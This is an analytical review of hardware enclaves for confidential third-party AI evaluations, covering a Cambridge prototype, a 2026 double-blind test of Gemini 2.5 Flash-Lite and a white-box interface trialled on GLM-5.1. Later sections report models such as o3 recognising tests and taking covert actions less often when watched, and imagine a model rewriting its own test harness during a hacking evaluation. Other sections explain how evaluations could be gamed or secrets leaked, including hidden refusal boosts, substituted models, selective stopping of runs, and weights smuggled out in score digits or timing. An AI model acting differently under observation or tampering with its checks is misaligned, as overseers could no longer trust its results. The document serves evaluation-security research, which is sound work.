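Schnabl and colleagues also listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on model size. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so a protected model no longer has to fit on one GPU.

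The start of each session may be harder to speed up. The design gives every user session a fresh enclave, and copying even this small model into one took up to two minutes. A real service would probably have to load the model into enclaves in advance.

### Testing one model and serving another

If the developer serves the compressed model that the evaluator tested, the deployment link is strong. The enclave hashes the weights it has loaded and would shut down if a single weight were changed. But the public then gets a weaker model, and a developer with a better one is unlikely to accept that.

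The protocol therefore also lets the developer serve the full model and display the compressed model's score. Schnabl and colleagues write that the Prepare attestation allows the developer to convince others that this is "a valid approximation". The attestation proves that one file came from the other by a published procedure, but not that the two models behave alike.

The prototype's results are a reason for doubt. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent in the enclave, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9 percent on the GPU. Compression doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap, because the two setups also allowed different input lengths. Formatting also lowered the enclave score. The marking program couldn't read about one answer in ten, and the model scored 57.4 percent on the rest. These results would not reassure a regulator testing for dangerous capabilities, because a compressed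 model that gives wrong or badly formatted answers could stay below a danger threshold that the full model crosses.

The paper's appendix compares versions of the model at two, four and eight bits, which gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies to 500 prompts. These counts are too small to show that even aggressive compression has little effect on toxicity, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest it may. Twelve toxic replies out of 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.4 to 4.1 percent. Each version could also have given toxic replies to different prompts, which the totals would not show.

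Those models also weren't chosen to cheat the test. A developer who knew that only the compressed version would be tested could look for a full model whose bad behaviour disappears when the weights are rounded, and the attestation would still be valid. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the Prepare step could also cover fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. People fine-tune a model to change how it behaves, so a user would learn even less from a proof that one model was fine-tuned from another.

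With GPU enclaves, the simplest solution is to test the full model instead of a compressed stand-in, as Imamura's design does when it certifies a language model. One enclave tests the weight file and signs the score. Later, an open-source server hashes the weights it has loaded and reports the hash to the user. If that hash matches the hash of the tested file, the score applies to the weights in use.

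The same weights can behave differently in a product than in a test. In the Cambridge tests, the model had short instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant" and randomness settings that varied by task. A commercial product might have pages of instructions and filters on inputs and outputs. The software that serves users is public under this protocol, so an expert could find the differences, but the score would still come from the test's setup. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* proposed certifying the whole system, including filters, which would solve this, but it noted that developers may change their systems more often than evaluators can test them.

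### Amazon as host and hardware maker

Schnabl and colleagues treat the cloud company as untrusted and the maker of the enclave hardware as trusted. In their prototype, Amazon is both: it operates the machine, designed the Nitro system that isolates the enclave, and runs the certificate authority that certifies the signatures. In the 2024 trial, AMD and NVIDIA at least vouched for the chips inside Microsoft's machine. A dishonest Amazon could attest to a program that never ran, and neither the developer nor the evaluator would have another company's signature to check it against.

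AWS advertises Nitro Enclaves mainly for a different purpose, which is to help customers protect sensitive data "from their own users and applications", so the intended threat is a careless or dishonest employee of the customer. Hugenroth and colleagues, who also used Nitro because its tools were accessible, call its trust model "slightly weaker" than Intel's or AMD's because the trusted parts sit outside the main processor.

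Schnabl and colleagues also rely on full memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access, but the prototype's m5 machines are not among the types that AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists as encrypting their memory. The Intel types on that list start one generation later, so renting a newer machine would fix the problem.

The protocol doesn't depend on Amazon. *Cove*, a later framework for assembling audits from reusable attested steps, includes a confidential benchmark that runs on Intel's enclaves through Phala, a cloud service. In that setup, one company makes the chip and another runs the service.

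The developer must also trust the regulator. In 2024, Anthropic could read the evaluation code before approving it. Here the evaluator's code stays secret from the developer, which protects the choice of metric, but the developer must rely on the regulator's assurance that the code won't try to copy the weights. The best protection is a strict limit on what can leave the enclave. A score from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most nine bits, while the compressed model contains about 32 billion. If $R$ could be free text, though, a malicious test could write pieces of the weights into it, and the enclave would publish them in a public log. The design calls for a single aggregated result, but the pseudocode never checks the form of $R$. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* had already listed theft of the weights by evaluators as unsolved for this kind of scheme.

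The answers to users remain a second way out, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

Either party can stop an audit by refusing to upload its half of the inputs. Both can check the enclave's attestation before uploading, and anyone else who rebuilds the public image can check it too. Few members of the public will check it by hand, so most will depend on an app or browser, which the developer may have supplied.

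### Using several kinds of enclave

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the parties could depend less on any one hardware maker by running every step on several kinds of enclave and deciding later which attestation to trust. They add that this makes results harder to forge but secrets easier to steal.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are three kinds of enclave, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one, and that the breaks are independent. If people accept a result only when all three enclaves agree, a forger has to break all of them:

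$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 = 0.0125\%.$$

But each enclave holds a complete copy of the weights and the questions, so a thief has to break only one:

$$1 - 0.95^3 = 0.142625 \approx 14.3\%.$$

With a single enclave, both risks would be 5 percent. Using three makes a forged result 400 times less likely and a leak almost three times more likely. The evaluator gets a more reliable result, but both sides' secrets are less safe. A leak would probably harm the developer more, because the evaluator can write new questions but the developer can't recall stolen weights.

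The benefit also depends on requiring all three attestations to agree. A reader who picks one to trust still has a 5 percent chance of picking a broken enclave. Hugenroth and colleagues can require agreement because they apply the idea to compiling software. A reproducible build gives an identical file on every machine, so one honest enclave is enough to expose a forgery. Language model tests can give different results on different machines. In the Cambridge prototype, the same compressed model with the same random seed scored 51.4, 52.6 and 48.6 percent on MMLU in three CPU setups. Three honest enclaves might therefore disagree by several points, and any rule that tolerates such differences lets a forger who has broken one enclave change the score within that tolerance.

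It is also optimistic to assume that the enclaves would fail independently. All three would run much the same public software, so one bug could expose them all, and some physical attacks work on chips from more than one maker. If the three always failed together, both risks would return to 5 percent and the extra enclaves would add no protection. If their weaknesses were partly related, the chance of a forgery would be between 0.0125 and 5 percent, and the chance of a leak between 5 and 14.3 percent.

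## The 2026 double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a test in which both sides put real secrets into an enclave, unlike the 2024 trial and the Cambridge prototype, which had no real secrets to protect. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and two outside evaluators supplied prompts that Google had never seen. The partners call the test double-blind because neither side could see what the other had supplied.

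Google had made Flash-Lite generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family, so the public had been using it for about a year. The weights and the code that runs them were still secret. It was a low-risk model to start with because the evaluators would have learned little from its answers that they couldn't learn as paying customers.

### The partners and their prompts

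The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined again provided PySyft, which holds each side's code until both approve it. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains industry benchmarks, provided AVERI's prompts.

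Those prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how safely a model responds to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for official tests. AVERI used a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Trask and colleagues (2026) write that this set covered subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts' suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure rules. MLCommons didn't share the prompts broadly even with the working groups that define the benchmark's hazards, which include AVERI.

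Singapore's institute used its own private set of prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined puts this test after AVERI's. Trask and colleagues describe only AVERI's test in detail and don't give the number of prompts in either.

A reserve set rules out the model having memorised these particular questions, but the test can still be familiar because a developer can train on the practice prompts. Singh and colleagues found that training on similar material raises scores. For a safety benchmark, practice prompts are published partly to allow such training. However, a model that has learned to refuse requests in AILuminate's style might still answer the same requests in a different style.

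The partners worry at least as much about accidental leaks as about cheating. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and zero-logging systems "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues largely agree but add that prompts could still end up in training data accidentally. They cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, which they say found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of AI governance news from MINT Research, notes that the study's abstract mentions "substantial instances" but gives no fraction.

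Nearly everything known about the test comes from the people who ran it. Half of the technical report's thirty authors list Google as an affiliation, and Andrew Trask, the lead author, lists both Google and OpenMined. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined. AVERI is more independent of Google. Brundage said on X that AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, although it accepts credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's.

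### Inside the enclave

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud A3 machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The processor's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) feature encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, much as AMD's feature did in 2024. The operating system came from Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product that combines an enclave with an attestation service. PySyft ran on it alongside Google's software for running Gemini and an NVIDIA toolkit for attesting the GPU.

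Google's model server exchanged data with the rest of the enclave through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. The weights arrived uncompressed, so AVERI didn't have to use a smaller substitute like the one in the Cambridge prototype. The choice of machine revealed something about the model's size. Unless part of the model stayed in the processor's memory, Flash-Lite had to fit in 80 gigabytes, which can hold at most 40 billion weights at 16 bits each or 80 billion at eight bits.

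Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and give no timings of their own. The figure is believable, since Chrapek and Copik measured a similar loss on the same kind of GPU. Trask and colleagues also give no figure for human time, which is a more serious omission. They call human coordination the main bottleneck, but their evidence comes from the 2024 trial, in which nobody had real secrets to argue over. In 2026 Google's lawyers and security staff did have something to protect, so the time they took would have been one of the most useful results of the test.

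In the test, AVERI received the model's full answers, whereas the design that Trask and colleagues propose gives the evaluator only aggregate metrics. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they entered the enclave and decrypted the answers, which its staff graded. OpenMined states that Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers. According to MINT Research, AVERI afterwards gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. None of the partners has published a score.

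Because AVERI graded the answers outside the enclave, it didn't have to show Google its marking method or turn human judgement into code. But no attestation covers what AVERI's staff did with the answers, so anyone who relied on a score would have to trust AVERI. The confidential report was also a second route by which information could leave the test, and no hardware controlled it. A useful account of how a model fails tends to include details of the prompts, and AVERI had to decide how much of that to tell Google.

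### Approving code that neither side may read

An enclave protects its user from the machine's owner, but Google and AVERI also needed protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in which two rich people want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave containing a short open-source program. Both read the program, check the measurement and send in their balances. The program outputs which of them has more money, deletes everything else and shuts down.

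This works because both parties can read the whole program. But in a model test, each side has to approve a program it isn't allowed to read, because the developer's inference code (the code that runs the weights) contains trade secrets and the evaluator's code may reveal what it is measuring.

The proposed answer is to let the developer show most of its inference code and redact the sensitive passages, provided that those passages call only functions on an agreed allowlist. Running a language model mostly means adding and multiplying large arrays of numbers, which can be done with public functions from open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. The developer only needs to hide which functions it uses and in what order. No function on the list may send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it could leave. OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks that the redacted passages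 comply when the developer submits the code, and the evaluator receives an attestation of the check along with the redacted version. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

Suppose the developer submits this program, in which the evaluator can read every line except the body of `hidden`:

```
def answer(prompt, weights):
    x = to_numbers(prompt)
    y = hidden(x, weights)   # may only add, multiply, compare
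    return encrypt_for_evaluator(y)
```

If the developer put a line in `hidden` that uploaded `x` to one of its own servers, syft-restrict would reject the program, because uploading isn't on the list of allowed operations. The rule therefore protects the evaluator from the most direct kind of leak without the evaluator having to see the line.

The allowlist does much less to establish that the result is genuine. The developer could write hidden code that compares `x` with typical harmful requests and, when they are similar, adds a large number to the score of the word "Sorry". That takes only comparison, multiplication and addition. The model would then refuse nearly everything in the test, and the evaluator would be testing a program that no customer uses. The developer could also load the weights of a more cautious model without changing the code. Both tricks comply with the allowlist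 because neither sends a prompt anywhere.

The same weakness can hurt the developer. If the evaluator's hidden scoring code can reach the weights, it can hide them in the score it returns. For example, if the true score is 0.87 and one of the weights is 0.3141, the code could multiply the weight by 0.01, add it to the score and return 0.873141. This looks like a precise score, but its last four digits are the weight's. Limits on the size and format of what leaves the enclave can contain this kind of theft, but the allowlist can't. In the Gemini test the danger was probably small, because AVERI only had to pass prompts to Google's model server and collect the answers.

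Hidden code can also pass on information without making a network call. If a redacted passage may contain loops, it could do a calculation once to signal a 0 and twice to signal a 1, and the host might read the pattern from the machine's timing or power use. At one bit per token, a 400-token answer would carry 400 bits, enough for 50 characters of the prompt. This would be a lot of effort for a developer to spend on a prompt about hate speech, and there is no sign that anyone tried it. But a rule about network calls doesn't prevent it, and that gap matters most when the developer who writes the hidden code also runs the machine.

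Even compiling the list requires care, because Python programs often store models in a format that can run code when a program opens the file. A harmless-looking function for loading data could therefore run instructions that syft-restrict never checked.

### Where the test departed from the design

Trask and colleagues are open about most of the ways in which the Gemini test fell short of their own scheme.

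| | As designed | In the Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted code | Calls only allowlisted functions | Included proprietary functions that nobody outside Google could fully check |
| Operating system | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurement | Source and reference values are public, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds |
| Attestation | Each party verifies it independently | Google's services sign and verify it |
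| What the evaluator receives | Aggregate metrics | The model's full answers |

The first departure is the most serious for AVERI. The scheme assumes that basic functions are public and only their arrangement is secret, but Google had written some of Gemini's functions itself. Replacing them all with open-source equivalents would have taken too much engineering for the project, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the setup. Trask and colleagues don't say how many such functions there were or what they did.

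So the allowlist, the report's most original idea, didn't cover all the code that handled AVERI's prompts. The enclave's operating system could have provided the same protection by denying the Gemini software any access to the network or to shared storage. It then wouldn't have mattered much what the hidden functions contained. Google's use of Unix domain sockets would fit such an arrangement, but Trask and colleagues don't describe one. Without it, AVERI had to trust that Google's engineers hadn't left anything harmful in those functions, either deliberately or by accident, such as an old logging command. The test was meant to prevent that kind of accident.

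The second departure is that AVERI couldn't use the enclave's measurement to confirm that the operating system was built from its public source code. Google publishes the source code of Confidential Space's system, along with the measurements that a genuine copy should produce, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires a private signing key that Google can't share, so nobody else can compile the source into the same file. AVERI could compare the enclave's measurement with Google's published value, but a match shows only that the machine was running the system Google said it was running.

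Outside testing fills part of this gap. NCC Group's *Public Report* describes a security assessment of Confidential Space, including its new support for Intel TDX, that Google commissioned in spring 2025. NCC Group mainly tested the live service, which is a good way to find flaws in a product as it stands. But an evaluator in the summer of 2026 can't learn from those tests what is in the build that its own enclave has just loaded.

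### Google as developer, host and verifier

The third departure concerns who checks the attestation. On a machine like this one, the Intel chip records the measurements. Google's attestation service then verifies them, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*. If they are in order, Google issues a signed token, which the other party receives. AVERI therefore relied on Google to confirm that Intel's evidence was good. The NVIDIA toolkit did not provide an independent check, because it was part of the software inside the enclave, and AVERI's knowledge of that software came from the same token.

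Trask and colleagues assume that only collusion between the cloud provider and the chip maker can break an enclave. This is reasonable when the cloud provider is a third party, as Microsoft was in 2024. In the Gemini test, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer that the evaluator wanted to keep out.

Google could have gained access to AVERI's prompts without Intel's help. Its attestation service could have signed a token for an altered operating system, or for an ordinary virtual machine with no encryption, and AVERI would have sent its prompts there. Google could also have left the attestation alone and used one of the functions that AVERI couldn't inspect, if that function had some way of getting data out. Defeating the protection would therefore take only a few departments of one company, rather than a conspiracy between two companies with different interests.

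It is still hard to see why Google would forge a token. It sells Confidential Space to customers in regulated industries such as healthcare, and a forgery would put that business at risk for prompts about a cheap, year-old model. Many employees would also have to keep quiet. The enclave does help protect against accidents, which the partners stress, even with Google in every role. In ordinary testing, prompts reach Google's servers in readable form, and a single careless setting could store them. Here Google's routine logging systems received only encrypted text, so except through the uninspected functions, nobody could have read the prompts without deliberately trying to. But the technical report's abstract promises "cryptographic guarantees" that the model's owner won't get the prompts, and a guarantee signed by that owner is weaker than the phrase suggests.

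Google gave up much less. The weights never left its own cloud, so its main exposure was to the code that AVERI submitted and to the answers that came out. This may be why Google agreed to the arrangement. Trask and colleagues write that model owners want to keep weights and inference code in their own infrastructure.

Google Cloud supports Intel's Tiber Trust Authority as an outside verifier of attestation for customers who don't want the company that runs the machine to also vouch for it. However, Google's announcement names the C3 series of machines, and the Gemini test used an A3. An evaluator could also check the hardware's evidence directly. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* describes how the security firm CENSUS built a complete attestation process on A3 machines with TDX and H100s and validated the chips' signed reports and chains of keys. This was a technical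 evaluation, not a product, but it suggests that AVERI wouldn't always have to take Google's token on trust.

Trask and colleagues promise only that future work will "revisit these security improvements" and the problem of running Gemini on open-source functions. For the operating system, a common remedy is to build the unsigned file reproducibly and attach the signature afterwards, so that outsiders can compare everything except the signature. The proprietary functions will be harder to deal with. Trask and colleagues' next milestone is a test across many machines with H100 or newer B200 GPUs, because the largest models now have more than a trillion weights. They also still want deferred execution to hide the model's architecture. A developer's methods for spreading a huge model over many GPUs are among its more valuable secrets, so a larger test may well contain more code that the evaluator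 can't read.

### Stopping and repeating runs

One party has to start the enclave and pay for it. Trask and colleagues write that this party gains a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off. They don't say who had it in the Gemini test, but it makes little difference, because Google owned the machine and could have cut the power anyway. The memory encryption that prevents a host from reading a program doesn't prevent the host from shutting it down.

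Whether this can bias a result depends on what the person at the switch knows. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 percent of all prompts of a certain kind, and each run tests it on 200 fresh ones. The rate that the evaluator measures will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. If the developer stops some runs at random, the average of the remaining runs is still 10 percent. Now suppose that it learns each result and allows publication only when the rate is below 10 percent. The average published rate falls to roughly

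$$0.10 - \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.083.$$

If it waits for five runs and publishes the best, the published result averages about 7.5 percent, even though the model hasn't changed and each run could carry a valid attestation.

Sending the answers only to AVERI therefore protected against selective stopping as well as leaks, since Google couldn't abandon a bad run without knowing it was bad. The test may not have been completely blind, though, because a host can time a run. A refusal is usually shorter than detailed instructions for a crime, so a run that takes unusually long may be going badly. An evaluator could hide this by making every answer take the same time, but that would waste some computing.

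The more obvious weakness is that either side could report results selectively after the run. Google received AVERI's findings in confidence and none were published, so the public can't tell whether Flash-Lite did well. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for "our methodology and findings", but its findings are all about the method. This is harmless in a first pilot, and a developer might never have agreed to one on other terms. If it became regular practice, developers could collect private results and publicise only the ones they liked. Similarly, an evaluator could run a test several times and report only the most striking score.

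The Cambridge protocol addressed this problem with a public log. Trask and colleagues don't describe one, and they publish neither the enclave's measurement nor its attestation token, so outsiders can't even confirm which software ran. To make its result credible, an evaluator could register the test beforehand, state how many runs it planned, and agree with the developer to publish every completed run.

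Legislation may take some of the choice away from developers. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and to publish summaries. Under such a law, a company can't hide that an audit took place, though a summary may leave out a good deal. Who chooses the auditor also matters. Brundage has suggested that audited companies could pay for the work without choosing the auditor.

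### A model that tampers with its own test

Trask and colleagues also speculate about testing highly advanced models for skills such as hacking. They write that if such a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that administers the test), the enclave's hash "would no longer match attestation and the instance would immediately come to a halt".

The mechanism they describe elsewhere in the report doesn't do this. Suppose a model is halfway through a hacking test when it finds a bug in the harness and changes the marking function in memory so that every attempt counts as a success. The chip took its measurement when the machine started and doesn't take another. If AVERI sent a fresh nonce and asked for a new report, it would get a new signature on the old measurement, which would still match. Trask and colleagues give a very similar example, warning that if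 an enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after an outside party had received the signed hash.

Intel's chips have runtime measurement registers, which Confidential Space uses. A register changes only when a program adds an entry to it. If the operating system records each new program before starting it, a verifier who asked for another report would see that a model had launched a new program in the usual way. Modifying a program already in memory would leave no trace in the registers. Changing the weights wouldn't show up either, because Google sent them in as data and nothing in the report indicates that the enclave hashed them.

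A mismatch wouldn't stop the machine by itself. Attestation produces a report, and somebody has to request it, compare it and act on it. An engineer could build a system that does this every few seconds and shuts the enclave down if something has changed. The operating system could also make program code read-only and check files on disk against stored hashes whenever it reads them. These defences are worthwhile, and a hacking test would need them, but attestation doesn't include them, so someone has to add and test them.

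Enclaves are built to keep the machine's operator out, not to contain a dangerous model. The encryption that hides AVERI's prompts from Google would also hide much of what a misbehaving model was doing, so Google's security staff would have less information than in an ordinary test. Blocking the enclave's network connections would still contain the model, as it would on any other computer.

### Whether the public model was the one tested

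Google loaded the weights into the enclave, and the evaluators relied on Google to identify them correctly. No published account of the test shows that they were the same weights that serve Google's customers. The technical report and OpenMined's announcement name the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Google DeepMind's announcement calls it only "a Gemini Flash Lite model". None of the three gives a hash of the weights or describes a comparison with the public service.

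Google had little to gain from substituting another model, since it knew the test was a pilot and no score has been published. It would have had more to gain if a score were going to be published. Meta submitted a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena, which did not use an enclave. An enclave that did not check the weights would not have prevented this, and would also have produced an attestation for the customised model.

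Trask and colleagues also don't say whether the enclave included the filters and built-in instructions that customers encounter. AVERI might have tested a bare model that is less safe than the product, or a version with stricter instructions.

Keeping the model and the test secret doesn't provide this link. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding secure devices to AI hardware, separates hiding the model and the test from verifying that the evaluation is running on the relevant model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that participants paid considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. They considered this achievable with current methods and commercially useful, because it would tell a user whether an outside evaluation still applied. In Google's case, both the enclave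 and the servers that answer the public would have to attest to a hash of the Flash-Lite weights, because outsiders would have to trust Google if it merely announced the hash.

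## Access to a model's internals inside an enclave

In the Gemini test, AVERI could read the model's answers but not the calculations behind them. In 2026, Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, proposed an enclave in which an evaluator could inspect and alter a model's inner workings without getting its weights. The think tank tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights that anyone can download.

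### What the answers don't show

The main reason to look inside a model is that it may be behaving well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in an evaluation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the model's rate of covert action rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and when they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

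A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. To detect this, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They collect activations from two contrasting sets of prompts and train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two apart. The simplest probe is a list of numbers $w$ that turns an activation $h$ into a score, $s = w \cdot h$. Using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, Anthropic found unwritten test awareness in its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for written awareness, so an evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of it.

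Evaluators also want to change activations, which they call steering. They add a chosen direction $v$ to what a layer computes,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic suppressed the directions associated with test awareness in two of its models, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Gradients, which measure how much an output would change if each number in the input changed slightly, help an evaluator find the part of a prompt that is driving an answer.

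Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should by default get whatever access the developer's own staff had. Apollo tests models for AI companies, so it could benefit from deeper access, but its best evidence about activations comes from Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its own model noticed a test. Anthropic's figures are less certain than they look, because a probe detects a pattern that accompanied test awareness in its training examples, and that pattern may also appear for other reasons. The access Apollo proposes would at least let someone outside Anthropic check the figures.

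A developer could provide access to a model's internals without an enclave by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators request activations through an interface, but it would then see every probe they used. If it knew which probe measured whether the model recognises tests, it could train the model until the probe's score dropped, even if the model still recognised them. Evaluators therefore have the same reason to hide their probes as they have to hide their test questions.

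### How much each signal gives away

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels of depth. Co-author Alejandro Tlaie also conducted Pour Demain's research.

| Depth | What the evaluator can get | Main added risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers, sometimes written reasoning or a version without safety training | Misuse of the unguarded version |
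| Grey-box | Word probabilities, some activations, retraining on chosen data | Discovery of the model's size and architecture |
| White-box | Full activations and gradients, and the power to change internal states | Recovery of internal parameters, possibly weights |

They then combine these depths with two other things evaluators need, information about the model and time, to define three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and the levels are an attempt to fill that gap. AL1 might be enough for a minor update, whereas AL3 would suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. Time is often scarcer than depth of access or information. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

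The last step of a language model shows why each extra signal is riskier than the one before. The model multiplies its final activations $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, by a large table of weights $W$:

$$z = W h.$$

The result $z$ contains one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those with high scores. A person who sees only the chosen token learns very little about $W$.

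If the evaluator receives all the scores, it can work out the model's width, $d$, which developers usually keep secret. There may be 150,000 scores, but they all come from $d$ numbers, so they can vary in only $d$ independent ways. The evaluator can find $d$ by collecting somewhat more than $d$ sets of scores and counting the independent directions among them.

If the evaluator also receives $h$, $W$ is the only unknown in the equation, and the evaluator can solve for all of it with linear algebra after $d$ sufficiently different prompts. Steering makes this even easier, because an evaluator who adds 1 to a single number in $h$ can read one column of $W$ from the change in the scores. The gradient of one score with respect to $h$ is a row of $W$.

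These calculations let the evaluator recover real weights without opening the weight file, but only those in the last table. The layers beneath it are much harder to extract because each mixes its own weights with the effects of many others. Charnock and colleagues cite work that recovered models' internal parameters in several such ways, but they think technical and legal safeguards can probably keep the risk acceptable.

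### An enclave with an interface and a guarded exit

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an abstract published by the machine learning conference ICML, describes a design in which an enclave holds the model and a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. A governed exit limits what the evaluator can take away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already argued that outsiders need to see more than a model's answers and considered how to make that access secure.

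An evaluator with a probe for test awareness might encrypt the probe and 500 prompts, send them to the enclave, and use the interface to apply the probe at layer 40 for every token the model produces. The interface reads the activations and computes the scores, and the activations never leave the enclave. The exit checks that the output is a list of scores of the agreed length before releasing it to the evaluator. If the evaluator requested the weights of layer 40 instead, the request would fail because the interface has no operation that returns weights.

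Pour Demain's version lets evaluators capture activations, steer the model, compute input gradients and analyse expert routing. Expert-routing analysis applies to models such as GLM-5.1 that contain many small sub-networks called experts. According to Vultr's *GLM 5.1*, the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. An evaluator might want to know, for example, whether the same few experts handle every question about nerve agents.

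The interface protects the weights only if evaluators are limited to its list of operations. The tool in Pour Demain's trial reads activations through hooks, small pieces of Python code that run whenever a layer runs. In PyTorch, the library behind most such software, a hook normally receives the layer as well as its activations, and the layer contains its weights. An evaluator that could submit its own hook could therefore copy the weights with one line of code. The parties would have to review any new operation before allowing it, so they would again face the problem of approving code that one side wants to hide.

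The evaluator could also be misled. A developer's secret model won't run on exactly the same software as GLM-5.1, and only the developer knows enough to connect the standard interface to it. The connecting code could return activations from the wrong layer, or subtract a little of whatever direction a probe is likely to look for. An evaluator could catch crude versions of this by steering the model and checking that its answers change, or by testing whether the final activations and scores fit a single table $W$. Neither check would confirm that activations labeled as layer 40 came from that layer.

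This design also conflicts with Trask and colleagues' aim of masking the model's architecture in the Gemini project's next system. Anyone who sees the activations from every layer can tell how many layers there are and how wide each one is. A developer could conceal both by allowing only probe scores, but the evaluator would still need to know the width of at least one layer to supply a probe of the right length, unless the enclave trains the probe itself.

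According to the abstract, the design can be deployed in three layouts, which distribute trust differently "to maximise provider participation". Testing is voluntary, so it makes sense to give reluctant developers a choice. But a developer may agree to take part because a layout gives it more control, so an evaluator should find out which layout was used before relying on the result.

The abstract also calls the underlying enclave technology "production-ready", but says the interface still has to be built and tested. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), is less confident. It values enclaves as an additional layer of defence but says they aren't secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. That is a serious objection if the administrator works for the evaluator or the developer.

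### The trial on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain ran its trial on Tinfoil Containers, a product for running software in attested enclaves. Tinfoil, which sells the product, also published the most detailed account of the trial, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). The title slightly overstates what was done, because the model used, GLM-5.1, has public weights. The trial tested whether the system could run a very large model at a tolerable speed, and no developer had to decide whether the system was safe enough for a model with secret weights.

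GLM-5.1 ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which together hold 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so it fits, but it wouldn't at two bytes. Pour Demain read activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Tinfoil (2026) found that nearly all public benchmarks of enclaves covered only a single GPU.

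McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33 to 38 percent to the running time with vllm-lens, compared with 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use of a model. The times in seconds in their table appear to come from a second model that they don't name, with GLM-5.1's percentages noted beside them.

| | Outside enclave | Inside enclave | Added by enclave | Same figure for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
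| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Slow mode, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Slow mode, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

So for GLM-5.1 itself the cost seems to have been 33.4 percent, and the 38 percent belongs to the other model.

The difference comes from how the main processor (the CPU) directs the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, which the CPU would normally have to launch one at a time. vLLM avoids this with CUDA Graphs, a feature that records the whole sequence once and lets the CPU replay it with a single instruction per token. But a replay runs entirely on the GPU and never runs the Python hooks that vllm-lens needs, so vllm-lens turns the feature off and the CPU has to launch every operation separately.

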